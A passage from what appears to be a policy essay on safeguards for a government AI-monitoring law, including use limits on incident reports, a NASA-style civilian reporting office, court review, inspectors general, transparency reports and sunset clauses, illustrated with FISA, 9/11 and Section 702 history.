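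The law could bar agencies from using safety reports for other purposes. An incident report, for example, couldn't affect a decision on a government contract, a tax audit or an employee's visa. The FBI's violations show that agencies don't always obey such limits. These limits are more credible if the system records every search, someone outside the agency reviews the records, and a company or employee can sue over a violation.

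Separating the collection of information from enforcement would address Michael's double role. Developers could send incident reports to a civilian office with no power over contracts or penalties, much as American pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration. The office would pass on a report only in circumstances defined by law, such as an imminent danger to life or a deliberate false statement.

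Separating intelligence from criminal investigation too strictly can be dangerous. In August 2001, an FBI agent in New York wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. Headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases and the information came from intelligence. The 9/11 Commission concluded that officials had misunderstood the rules, which were so complicated that mistakes were easy to make. An AI law with a similar separation would need a short list of exceptions that officials could apply correctly even when tired or under pressure.

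Court approval is most useful for the most intrusive demands, such as those for identified users' logs or employees' private messages. Requiring it for every compute report would waste judges' time. But courts may rarely refuse. From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, although its defenders reply that judges often made the government fix weak applications first. An independent lawyer arguing against an AI demand would help judges assess it, but they may still defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court in Washington did.

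Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read secret files and interview staff. They gave the fullest accounts of how the FBI handled the Phoenix memo and how the SEC missed Madoff, but both accounts came years too late to help. Their independence is also limited. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate the eight who sued.

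Public reporting would let outsiders notice changes in how officials use their powers. An AI overseer could publish every six months how many demands it made of each company, what kinds of records it sought, how many people's data it saw and how often it delayed a model. Including the number of people matters because it is easy to leave out. The NSA, for example, has always refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702, so neither Congress nor the public can tell how fast the number is growing.

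Expiry dates force Congress to reconsider a power after the emergency that produced it. Leicht cites the Patriot Act, passed in a hurry after September 11, as a warning about laws that give the executive too much power. But Section 702 shows two ways an expiry date can go wrong. It lapsed in June 2026 partly because of a dispute over an intelligence nomination, which had little to do with whether the programme worked. Collection then continued under existing court approvals.

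A monitoring law could avoid both problems by making some powers permanent and others temporary. Requirements to report compute and incidents, which reveal little about individuals, could be permanent, so that a dispute in Congress wouldn't leave the government without warning. Access to staff messages and user logs could end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Existing court approvals would end at the same time, and the government would have to delete the data within 90 days.
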